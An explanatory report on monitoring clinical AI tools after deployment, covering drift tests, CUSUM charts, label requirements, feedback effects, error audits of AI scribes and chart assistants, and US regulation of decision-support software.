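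| Inputs and scores | The model's recent inputs and outputs | Changes in patients, codes or equipment | A change in risk among patients with the same inputs | Days to weeks |
| Performance | Labels (recorded outcomes) | Falling accuracy or calibration | Small declines, and failures in small groups | Weeks to years |
| Effect on care | Records of what staff did and how patients fared | Alerts that staff ignore or that do not help | The reason for the change | Months to years |

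### System checks

Logs record whether the scheduled job ran, how long it took and which inputs arrived. If a model is supposed to score patients every 15 minutes, an engineer can set an alert for when the model has produced no scores for an hour.

Some inputs are always missing, so a hospital has to compare the number missing with its normal range. Suppose a model scores 200 patients a day and 60% of them normally have no troponin result. On most days, between 106 and 134 patients will lack one. If the laboratory changes its troponin code, the count jumps to 200 and the fault is obvious the same day. If only one ward of 20 patients loses its feed, the hospital-wide count rises by about eight, which is within the normal range. A separate count for each ward would reveal the fault, because all 20 patients there would lack a result.

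These counts may catch a large share of failures, since missing and late inputs accompanied the decline in the four live systems described in the previous section. But system checks can't detect when a nurse enters 16 breaths a minute out of habit instead of measuring the rate.

A hospital that bought its tool may not be able to see the logs. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to get processing times and failure rates from the supplier. It also advises them to keep an inventory of their AI devices, listing each one's current version and year of installation. The exact date would be more useful than the year, because staff could then see whether a sudden change in results followed an update.

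### Changes in inputs and scores

The next step is to compare recent data with data from a period when the model worked well. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same population.

One of these, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of last year's patients had a risk score below 10 and only 67% of this year's do, the gap at that score is 3 percentage points. For two samples of *n* patients each, the largest gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ *n*). This threshold is 19 percentage points for samples of 100 patients but only 1.9 points for samples of 10,000.

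Input tests can raise alarms when accuracy has not changed. One reason is that large samples make small changes statistically significant. With 10,000 patients a month, a rise of about a year in their average age could trigger an alarm, but few models would predict any worse as a result. Another reason is the number of tests. Michigan's *C. difficile* model has 8,070 inputs, so testing each one at the 5% level would produce up to about 400 false alarms per round even if nothing had changed.

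A large, real shift can also be harmless if the model gives the input little weight or handles the new patients well. This may have been true of the inputs that shifted most in the Veterans Health Administration's risk score. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring, mostly outside medicine, and stresses that many shifts do no harm and that some failures produce no detectable shift. For example, concept drift can ruin a model's calibration without changing its inputs.

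Leest and colleagues recommend interpreting an alarm alongside other information about the system. If the average age of patients drops, the cause could be a new children's ward or an interface that has stopped sending some birth dates. A log of ward openings, software updates and new guidelines would help an engineer tell which it is.

Watching the model's outputs is often more practical than watching thousands of inputs. At a site that screens 60 women a day, the mammography upgrade described earlier would have raised the number flagged from about 10 to nearly 30, a change that staff could spot on the first day. A smaller change is harder to interpret because it may be correct. A sepsis model, for example, should flag fewer patients when fewer are ill.

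### A warning about a single scan

Distribution tests apply to a whole batch of patients, so a radiologist cannot use them to decide whether to trust a single result. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford method meant to help with that decision for software that detects bleeding in the brain. The method, called the Ensemble Monitoring Model, runs five other models on the same scan and counts how many agree with the main one. The radiologist can be more confident in the result if all five agree, and should look again or ask a colleague if few do. The method needs only the main model's output, so it also works with commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

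The team tested the method on nearly 3,000 stored scans. When the main model reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy enough to outweigh the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When the main model reported no bleed, the warnings helped only if bleeds were fairly common.

Suppose the main model misses 10% of bleeds and wrongly reports a bleed in 5% of healthy patients. Suppose also that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the main model's correct "no bleed" results as doubtful.

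| Bleeds per 1,000 scans | Bleeds the main model misses | False warnings on "no bleed" results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 47 |
| 300 | 30 | 33 |

Where bleeds are rare, radiologists would have to recheck 47 normal scans for a chance of finding one missed bleed.

The monitor tends to fail on very subtle bleeds and on features that look like bleeding, both of which are also hard for radiologists. Agreement among the models is therefore least reliable on the scans where a second opinion would be most useful. The monitor also performed unevenly across age, sex and racial groups. Each new use requires labelled scans to train the five models.

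### Why labels limit speed

How long it takes to confirm a fall in accuracy depends mainly on how many patients have the condition. Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity was 60% at go-live (*p*₀) and has since fallen to 50% (*p*₁). The number of sepsis cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is:

*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

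*n* = (0.96 + 0.42)² ÷ 0.01 = about 190

If 3.3% of stays involve sepsis, as at Tufts, a hospital needs about 5,800 stays to see 190 cases. The table shows how this changes with the size of the fall.

| Fall in sensitivity | Sepsis cases needed | Stays needed | Time at 500 stays a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 47 | 1,400 | 3 months |
| 60% to 50% | 190 | 5,800 | 1 year |
| 60% to 55% | 760 | 23,000 | Almost 4 years |

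These figures apply if the hospital knows the original 60% exactly. If it also has to estimate the 60% from a sample, it needs nearly 390 cases from each period to detect a fall to 50%. It also has to wait for outcomes to reach the record.

Tufts, with more than 10,000 stays a month, would need just over two weeks to collect enough cases to detect a fall to 50%. A small hospital can rely on performance checks to reveal a collapse but not a gradual decline, so it has more reason to monitor the model's inputs and scores.

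### A control chart

Instead of waiting for a fixed number of cases, a hospital can update a control chart as results come in. Factories have long used such charts to spot faults in production. A common type is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to a signal:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest measurement and μ is its expected value. The allowance *k* stops the total, *S*ₜ, from growing through ordinary variation, and is usually half the change the hospital wants to detect. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of good results cannot offset a later decline. The chart signals when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit, *h*.

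Suppose a hospital groups its confirmed sepsis cases into batches of ten and counts how many the model missed in each. If the model's sensitivity is 60%, the hospital expects four misses per batch, so μ = 4. To detect a fall in sensitivity to 50%, which would mean five expected misses per batch, it sets *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Batch | Cases missed (*x*ₜ) | *x*ₜ − 4 − 0.5 | *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
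| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 5.5 (signal) |

No single batch here is alarming, since even an unchanged model would have seven or more misses in about one batch in 18. The chart signals at batch 9 because the misses keep accumulating. The total was last at zero in batch 4, which suggests the problem began soon after. An engineer would look for a software update or a new form from around that time.

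With these settings, the chart would take nine or ten batches on average, or fewer than 100 cases, to detect a fall to 50%. That is faster than collecting 190 cases, but the chart would also give about one false alarm for every 700 cases if the model had not changed. Raising *h* would make false alarms rarer and detection slower.

### Getting more from each label

Labelling a case often requires a clinician to read the patient's record. Dolin and colleagues propose ways to reduce this work. They distinguish a change in the data from a fall in performance that exceeds a set tolerance. A hospital might accept a fall of up to five percentage points, in which case a smaller fall would never trigger an alarm, however many patients the hospital has.

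They also suggest *active labelling*, in which an algorithm picks the most informative records to label. In the earlier Tufts example, the model left 860 of every 1,000 patients unflagged, including 13 with sepsis. A clinician who reviewed 100 unflagged records at random would find only one or two of the 13. If ten of them were among the 200 unflagged patients with the highest scores, reviewing 100 of those 200 would find about five. The hospital would still need to sample some low-scoring patients and weight the results, or its estimate of sensitivity would leave out the septic patients with the lowest scores.

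A hospital can also use a substitute label that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that substitutes can become less reliable over time. A hospital could then mistake a change in the substitute for a change in the model. They argue for this approach but do not test it in a hospital.

### The pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a simpler approach that a department could start with few resources. Its example is an audit of software that checks chest X-rays for a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall).

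The department first runs the audit in shadow mode and then repeats it after go-live. In the basic version, staff review every X-ray that the AI flagged over a set period and calculate the PPV. They also check whether emergency department staff had recognised the pneumothorax before the radiology report arrived, which shows whether the AI could have told them anything new. The basic version does not show how many cases the AI missed.

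In the fuller version, software searches the radiology reports for mentions of pneumothorax, and experts review each case where the AI's result differs from the report. The department can then calculate sensitivity, specificity and an "enhanced detection rate", the share of all confirmed cases that the AI detected but the report missed. If the audit confirmed 50 cases and the AI detected four that the reports missed, the rate would be 8%. A pneumothorax missed by both the report and the AI would count as a correct negative, so the audit probably makes both look more sensitive than they are.

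Between full audits, the department can track how often the AI and the reports disagree, without establishing which was right. In the College's invented example, a rise from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. Whether that is a sensible trigger depends on the number of X-rays. A rise from 6 disagreements to 16 is unlikely to be chance if each cycle has 200 X-rays, but a rise from 3 to 8 could well be if each has 100. The disagreement rate can also rise because the radiologists have changed, for instance after new staff join.

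### Monitoring two NHS trusts from one dashboard

A single hospital may see too few cases to recognise a problem that would be clear across several. Luis and colleagues tested FAMOS, a monitoring platform, on two chest X-ray products. It processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary results, so patients' data stay on site. Results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image entered the system.

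FAMOS uses three kinds of check, none of which needs labels. It monitors inputs by converting each X-ray into a set of numbers and flagging images far from the average. It flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at one trust, and most of these had a visible explanation, such as poor positioning or an implant. The number flagged is weak evidence of a problem by itself, because the researchers based the threshold on the most unusual tenth of the same images, so slightly fewer than 10% would have exceeded it even if every image had been good.

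FAMOS monitored outputs with CUSUM charts for each finding that the products can report, such as a mass in the centre of the chest. The charts were adjusted for patients' age and sex and set to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. Four findings produced signals, some or all of which may be false alarms. Each chart had a 5% chance of signalling when nothing had changed, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each of the two products reported 20 findings, there would be 80 charts (one for increases and one for decreases in each finding), and about four would signal by chance.

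The third check measured how often readers accepted the AI's output over ten sessions. Acceptance stayed at around 72% at one trust and rose from about 70% to more than 80% at the other, although no single reader's CUSUM chart crossed its limit. In Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, the chief executive of the company behind FAMOS attributes one site's results to automation bias. The study reaches a more cautious conclusion, that without labels its data could not show whether readers had become careless or had correctly learned that the AI was usually right.

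Luis and colleagues could report the input and output checks for only one of the two trusts, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and nobody had extracted the other trust's data in time. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow decline in a model's performance needs to keep its monitoring data for much longer than 30 days.

### Allowing for staff who act on predictions

All the performance checks so far assume that the model did not change the recorded outcomes. If it did, this feedback effect lowers the observed PPV and can make the model look better than it is at identifying patients who will stay well.

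Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine the simple remedy of monitoring only the patients who did not receive extra treatment. These patients have lower risks on average, so their overall outcome rate or AUROC would be misleading. But the hospital can still check calibration by comparing patients with the same score.

Tracking how often untreated patients become ill works if, among patients with the same score, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. It can also work if doctors do pick out the sicker patients, as long as they keep doing so to the same extent. Suppose that 30% of all patients with a certain score would become ill without treatment, but only 22% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat those who look worst. The 22% underestimates the true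 risk, but a rise to 32% would still show that something had changed.

The researchers tested the method on stored records from a University of California, San Francisco registry of 2,434 patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The simulated monitoring began in December 2019. The chart suggests that the model's calibration began to worsen in May 2020, but the alarm came only late that year. This was slow even though the team had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, which makes a chart signal sooner.

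Doctors' trust in the model can delay detection further. In simulations where risk had changed mainly among high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to signal if doctors treated nearly everyone the model flagged. Few of the affected patients went untreated, so there was little evidence of the change.

A hospital can instead give more weight to the untreated high-risk patients it does have. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a readmission model whose predictions help doctors decide who gets an early follow-up appointment. If 80% of similar patients get an appointment, each one who doesn't counts as five. The method fails when every similar patient gets an appointment, because there are no untreated patients to count. Randomly assigning appointments would avoid the problem,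 but a hospital may be unwilling to withhold care from high-risk patients.

In 12 simulated settings, a chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to signal when risk changed for all patients, partly because the PPV had already dropped when doctors began to act on the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. The method that most reliably detected a change compared each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the care that patient had received, and looked for groups whose predicted risks were too extreme. This method needs a model that makes a separate prediction for each treatment option, which the sepsis and deterioration tools described earlier do not appear to do.

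### Effect on care

A model can pass every accuracy check and still achieve nothing, so a hospital also needs to monitor what happens after a prediction. Changes in staff behaviour, such as how quickly staff respond to alerts, reveal problems much sooner than death rates do. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of alerts answered within an hour takes about 140 alerts, which a hospital with 500 stays a month would have in two months at the Tufts alert rate. Detecting a rise in deaths from 3.0% to 3.3% of stays would take about 26,000 stays, or more than four years at the same hospital. Even then, the hospital would need one of the comparison groups discussed earlier to tell whether the tool had caused the rise.

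*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care combines these checks in a three-part framework covering system integrity, performance and impact. Each deployed tool has a monitoring plan that states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the measurement changes and what they should do. The aim is to connect every measurement to a decision, such as updating or retiring the tool. The table adds typical measures and staff roles from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which is a weaker source because it is a software vendor's summary of the paper.

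| Part | Question | Typical measures | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Is it running? | Uptime, response time, errors | Data engineers |
| Performance | Is it accurate? | PPV, drift, comparison with labels | Data scientists and clinical informatics staff |
| Impact | Is it useful? | Use by staff, user feedback, effects on workflow | Analysts and the department that owns the tool |

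One of these plans covers a model that looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* explains that the model's results prompt a questionnaire about symptoms, which helps doctors identify patients with the disease. According to OwnYourAI, the impact review found that some steps in this process had missed their targets. The team changed the workflow, and more patients then had a diagnostic work-up. A plan that tracked only uptime and accuracy would probably not have detected this problem, and retraining the model would not have solved it.

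### Which methods have run in live hospitals?

People have the most experience with the simpler checks. Stanford uses its framework in daily operations, and Corbin and colleagues built software there that tracks deployed models. Luis and colleagues also cite monitoring programmes in routine use at the Mayo Clinic and Unilabs, a diagnostics company.

| Method | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
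| System checks, dashboards and impact reviews | Live hospital systems |
| Tracking AUROC and calibration against labels | Live hospital systems |
| FAMOS | Stored X-rays, with readers reviewing cases for the study |
| Ensemble Monitoring Model | Stored brain scans |
| CUSUM charts that allow for treatment | Simulations and stored surgical records |
| Pneumothorax audit | Example protocol, without results |

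Live results can be noisy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, cites a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period. A hospital that looked at only two of those quarters might have concluded that the model was failing or improving.

Many hospitals don't monitor their models regularly. In the interviews reported in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. One medical informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier their centre had monitored nothing, and that it began with yearly checks.

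A hospital could measure how many failures its monitor catches by copying its live data feed, adding faults such as a renamed laboratory code or a wrong unit, and timing how long each alarm takes. To test whether the monitor detects a drop in accuracy, the hospital could alter a known share of the model's scores. These tests would put no patients at risk and would show which failures the monitor misses and a clinician would have to notice. Running the monitor in a live hospital does not show how many failures it catches. The FAMOS study, for instance, did not include a known failure for the platform to find.

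## How do language-model tools change the problem?

A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient. A draft note has no single correct version to check against, because two good doctors would write up the same consultation differently and both notes could be right. A language model can also write a fluent sentence about something that never happened, or leave out something that did. Sensitivity and PPV can't be calculated for these tools until someone defines what counts as an error.

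The tools are also harder to define. Hospitals usually rent the underlying model from a supplier, which can change or withdraw it. The output depends on the prompt (the written instructions) and on which parts of the record the software retrieves, so changing either changes the tool. Staff can type any request into a chart assistant, including requests nobody tested.

### From microphone to signed note

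For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 recorded or invented consultations through three commercial note-drafting tools, often called AI scribes, and examined the 565 resulting notes. The first four errors in the table come from their audit. They had only the finished notes, so the step where each error arose is a best guess.

| Step | How an error can enter | How someone can catch it |
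|---|---|---|
| Microphone | A patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, and the note records an aspirin allergy | The doctor repeats the answer aloud |
| Transcript | Cetraben, a skin cream, becomes cetirizine, an allergy drug | Software compares drug names with the patient's prescriptions |
| Patient details | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note gives it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand | The EHR supplies the name, age and sex |
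| Draft | The doctor suggests a thumb splint and immediately changes the plan, but the note records the splint as applied | A second model compares the draft with the transcript |
| Review | The doctor is running late and skims the draft | The doctor checks drugs, allergies and the plan before signing |
| Signed note | Staff copy the error into later notes | The patient or another clinician notices it |

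The aspirin error occurred in a consultation about chest pain and could have led staff to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

When a doctor reviews a note drafted by a language model, omissions are harder to catch than errors in the text because the doctor has to remember what is missing. One product repeatedly left out the working diagnosis but kept the advice that followed from it, so the note still read well. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, further weakens the doctor's signature as a safeguard.

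### Time saved in randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial at UCLA, ending in January 2025, that randomised 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Nabla cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with usual care (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The change with DAX Copilot was 1.7% and not statistically significant. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group. The 23-second difference would save a doctor who writes 20 notes a day about eight minutes a day.

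Low use may explain part of this small effect, since doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, the tool cut note time in them by about a third (9.5 ÷ 29.5), although doctors may have picked the visits where it would help most.

A multistate stepped-wedge trial of 66 practitioners, led by the University of Wisconsin, found a larger saving over 24 weeks of 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke tried two unnamed products in random order. One saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other, but after-hours work in the EHR hardly differed.

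The largest observational study compared 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 21% of whom had adopted an AI scribe. According to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026), adopters' documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes but their total time in the EHR fell by only 13.4, so some of the saving probably went to other work in the record. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports the greatest savings among clinicians who used the tool in more than half their visits. Heavier use may save more time, or clinicians who save the most time may use the tool more.

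Scribes may be easier to justify as a way to make doctors' work less tiring. Both UCLA products appeared to reduce doctors' exhaustion, and the multistate trial also found a reduction. But the doctors rated their own exhaustion and knew which group they were in. Doctors' impressions of time saved can also differ from measurements. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a Stanford pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of hospital stays. Two-thirds of the physicians felt that it saved them time, but the measured saving was not statistically significant.

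Writing notes faster can also shift work to whoever reads them, if the notes get longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which documentation time fell modestly and the notes got longer.

### How many notes contain an error?

Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of their 565 notes. The figure falls to 24.8% if we exclude invented identities and dates, which a tool connected to the EHR might avoid. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, had to reject any suspected error they could reasonably defend, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. A doctor who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 of the other findings they checked.

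These error rates depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions, and also on the choice of model. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict process found errors in 27.8%. When Claude Opus 5 was told to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found errors in 96.5% of the same notes. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 54.8% of the notes and Claude Opus 5 alone flagged 27.8%. A supplier's claim of a 5% error rate therefore means little without the name of the reviewing model and its instructions.

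Evidence from live use is thinner. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot in which physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. That is close to the 15.4% in the audit, but the physicians may have missed some omissions because they had forgotten the details themselves. In the UCLA trial, doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, found scribes recording the wrong drugs and diagnoses.

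Human notes contain errors too, so a hospital needs to compare them with the AI's. The US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was especially large for a patient with back pain. The Hospitalist gives average scores for that visit of 43.8 out of 50 for people and 20.3 for the AI scribes. However, the people were working from recordings, and a doctor finishing notes after a full clinic might do worse. Fox and colleagues cite research in which two ratings of the same emergency notes barely correlated, using the original version of the scale used to score the notes in this study.

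### Checking drafts in routine use

The most direct check is for clinicians to compare a random sample of notes with the recordings. This finds common errors more reliably than rare, dangerous ones. If 1% of notes contain an error that could seriously harm someone, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Reviewers also need a written standard and some practice with it. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

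Hospitals can also measure *edit distance*, the number of words or characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the signed note. This is easy to calculate because the software already holds both texts. However, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In the audit, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and one note recorded half that dose. Changing "500 mg" to "1 g" would fix this serious error by editing only a few characters. A doctor may also rewrite a whole paragraph for style without correcting any errors. If a draft has no edits, it may have needed no changes, or the doctor may not have read it.

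Edit distance is more useful for spotting sudden changes. If doctors in one clinic usually change 20 words per note and start changing 60 the week after an update, someone should look at the drafts. Researchers can also classify the edits. Deleting "possible", for example, can make a suspected condition read as a confirmed diagnosis. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares drafts with final notes for changes to words that express uncertainty.

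User feedback reveals kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses 428 comments from 279 physicians, who reported invented diagnoses, examinations and drugs, and wrong vaccination records. Comments cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because most users never send any. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that hospitals cannot rely on complaints and later audits alone, and combines them with live technical monitoring and tests against a written rubric.

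A second model can grade every note, which would be impractical for a team of clinicians. Such graders are fairly good at checking what a note contains. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which the best one agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries.

Language-model graders are much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by the same team, used pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a grader gave the flawed note the lower score. Random guessing would score 0.5. Eight grader designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

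Graders did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The team tested one version that checked each fact separately and another that did everything in one prompt. At the live pilot's rate, 180 of every 1,000 notes would have an omission.

| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms on sound notes | Per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 44 caught, 136 missed, 22 false alarms |
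| One prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 66 caught, 114 missed, 51 false alarms |

Either method would give reviewers a short list containing many real problems but would miss most omissions. The alarm thresholds also did not transfer to notes from the commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own. Clinicians still need to read some notes that the grader passed.

### Changes to the model, the prompt and the data

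The researchers had no version number for any of the three scribes in the audit, so they could only record the dates of the notes. Without version numbers, a hospital cannot easily tell whether an update changed its notes. It could run a fixed set of test recordings through the tool every month and compare the drafts. The model that grades the drafts also has to stay the same, because replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 would have doubled the measured error rate on the same sample of 115 notes.

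Prompts also need version control, as Duke's experience shows. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a chart assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT models and links each claim to its source in the record. Users can save prompts for reuse, and each saved prompt has an identifier. Scout logs every use with the response and its sources, so staff can retest a prompt after a model change and find out who received a faulty answer.

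In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary prompt found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and calculated the wrong total. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors describe doses could spot the error. The team told the model to copy drug information word for word and never calculate a dose. They added this instruction to the prompt under test, then to the saved version, and finally to Scout's general instructions, which apply to all users.

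How far back a tool searches can also affect its answers. Duke removed the option to search a patient's entire history with one click, partly because those searches cost a median of $1.51, against $0.13 for a 30-day search. The replacement covers two years, and users must enter dates to go back further. This is a sensible way to save money, but a doctor who asks about past operations may now get a different answer from the same model and prompt.

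Duke requires more evidence as more people use a prompt. To share a prompt with up to about five colleagues, a team must test it on at least five patients and score above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. If each patient counts as a pass or a fail, a prompt tested on five patients has to pass all five. A prompt that gives an inaccurate answer for one patient in five would still pass the accuracy test about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%). Wider use requires at least 30 test runs and central review.

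Most requests never go through this process. Users had saved 752 prompts by August 2026, two of which were approved for use across the health system. Saved prompts accounted for 19% of the 80,465 tasks, while more than half used a prompt that nobody had applied to another patient. Limiting staff to approved prompts would make testing easier, but Yeh and colleagues found that restrictions led people to keep their prompts in personal documents, where nobody could monitor them.

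### Stanford's chart assistant

Stanford opened its own assistant, ChatEHR, to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 people had completed the training and become routine users, with about 100 active on a typical day. ChatEHR can switch between several language models depending on how much of the record it has to read.

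The team uses the three-part monitoring framework from the previous section. For automated tasks with a fixed prompt, they keep a set of cases with answers clinicians have agreed on, and rerun it whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. Rerunning set cases does not work for open-ended questions, so they sort the logs by type of request and check the most common type, summaries.

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked 719 summaries from the first 12 weeks against the patients' records. It found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. Half of the summaries contained at least two such errors. In an earlier pilot, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

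These counts could be too high or too low. For each part of a summary, the grader received at most 200 short passages from the record, so it could mark a true statement as a hallucination if the evidence was elsewhere in the record. It did not check for omissions. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with its verdicts on these summaries.

Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. Users may have considered most errors minor, or they may not have noticed them. ChatEHR clearly helped in some cases. One user could not identify a tumour after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR then found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led to a definite answer.

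Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat tool saves $2.2 million of staff time a year, but they assumed that each query saves ten minutes. Duke has better evidence from a randomised crossover trial in late 2025, in which Scout cut task completion time by 37.6%. Scout's answers were more complete than those staff produced without it. They also met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority in accuracy, which rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found no invented content, although a sample of that size could easily miss a rate of one in 100.

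No one knows whether doctors keep checking the answers once they are used to the tool. Shah and colleagues plan to link each fact to its source, as Scout already does, and suggest tracking how often users open the source documents. If doctors open fewer sources while the tool's error rate stays the same, more errors will probably reach patients' notes.

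## What do regulators require after a tool is on the market?

When testers found that Scout was miscalculating doses, Duke could rewrite its instructions without asking anyone for permission. The maker of a tool that reads chest X-rays may need a regulator's permission for a similar change, because the law treats that tool as a medical device. Device makers must also carry out *post-market surveillance*, which means monitoring a device's safety and performance after it goes on sale. Most of these duties don't apply to software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device.

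### Which tools count as medical devices?

What regulators require depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the US definition of a medical device as broad, covering any software meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The table shows how the rules usually apply to three kinds of tool.

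| Tool | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads X-rays | Device | Device | Device |
| Sepsis score built into the EHR | Disputed | Device, if it informs diagnosis or treatment | Device, on the same condition |
| Note-drafting tool | Usually not a device if it only records the visit | Depends on the intended purpose | Probably a device if it summarises with generative AI |

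In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the US definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), which rules out the X-ray tool. It must work from medical information about the patient, and its advice must go to a health professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that clinicians do not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

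The last condition is the hardest for a sepsis score to meet. A nurse who gets a phone alert from the second version of Epic's sepsis model can hardly review how its many decision trees produced the score. A vendor could answer that the screen lists the main factors behind each score. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the stricter view in its 2022 guidance, which listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Practice has been uneven, though. When the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool from the company Prenosis, in April 2024, hundreds of hospitals had already been using Epic's model for years without FDA authorisation.

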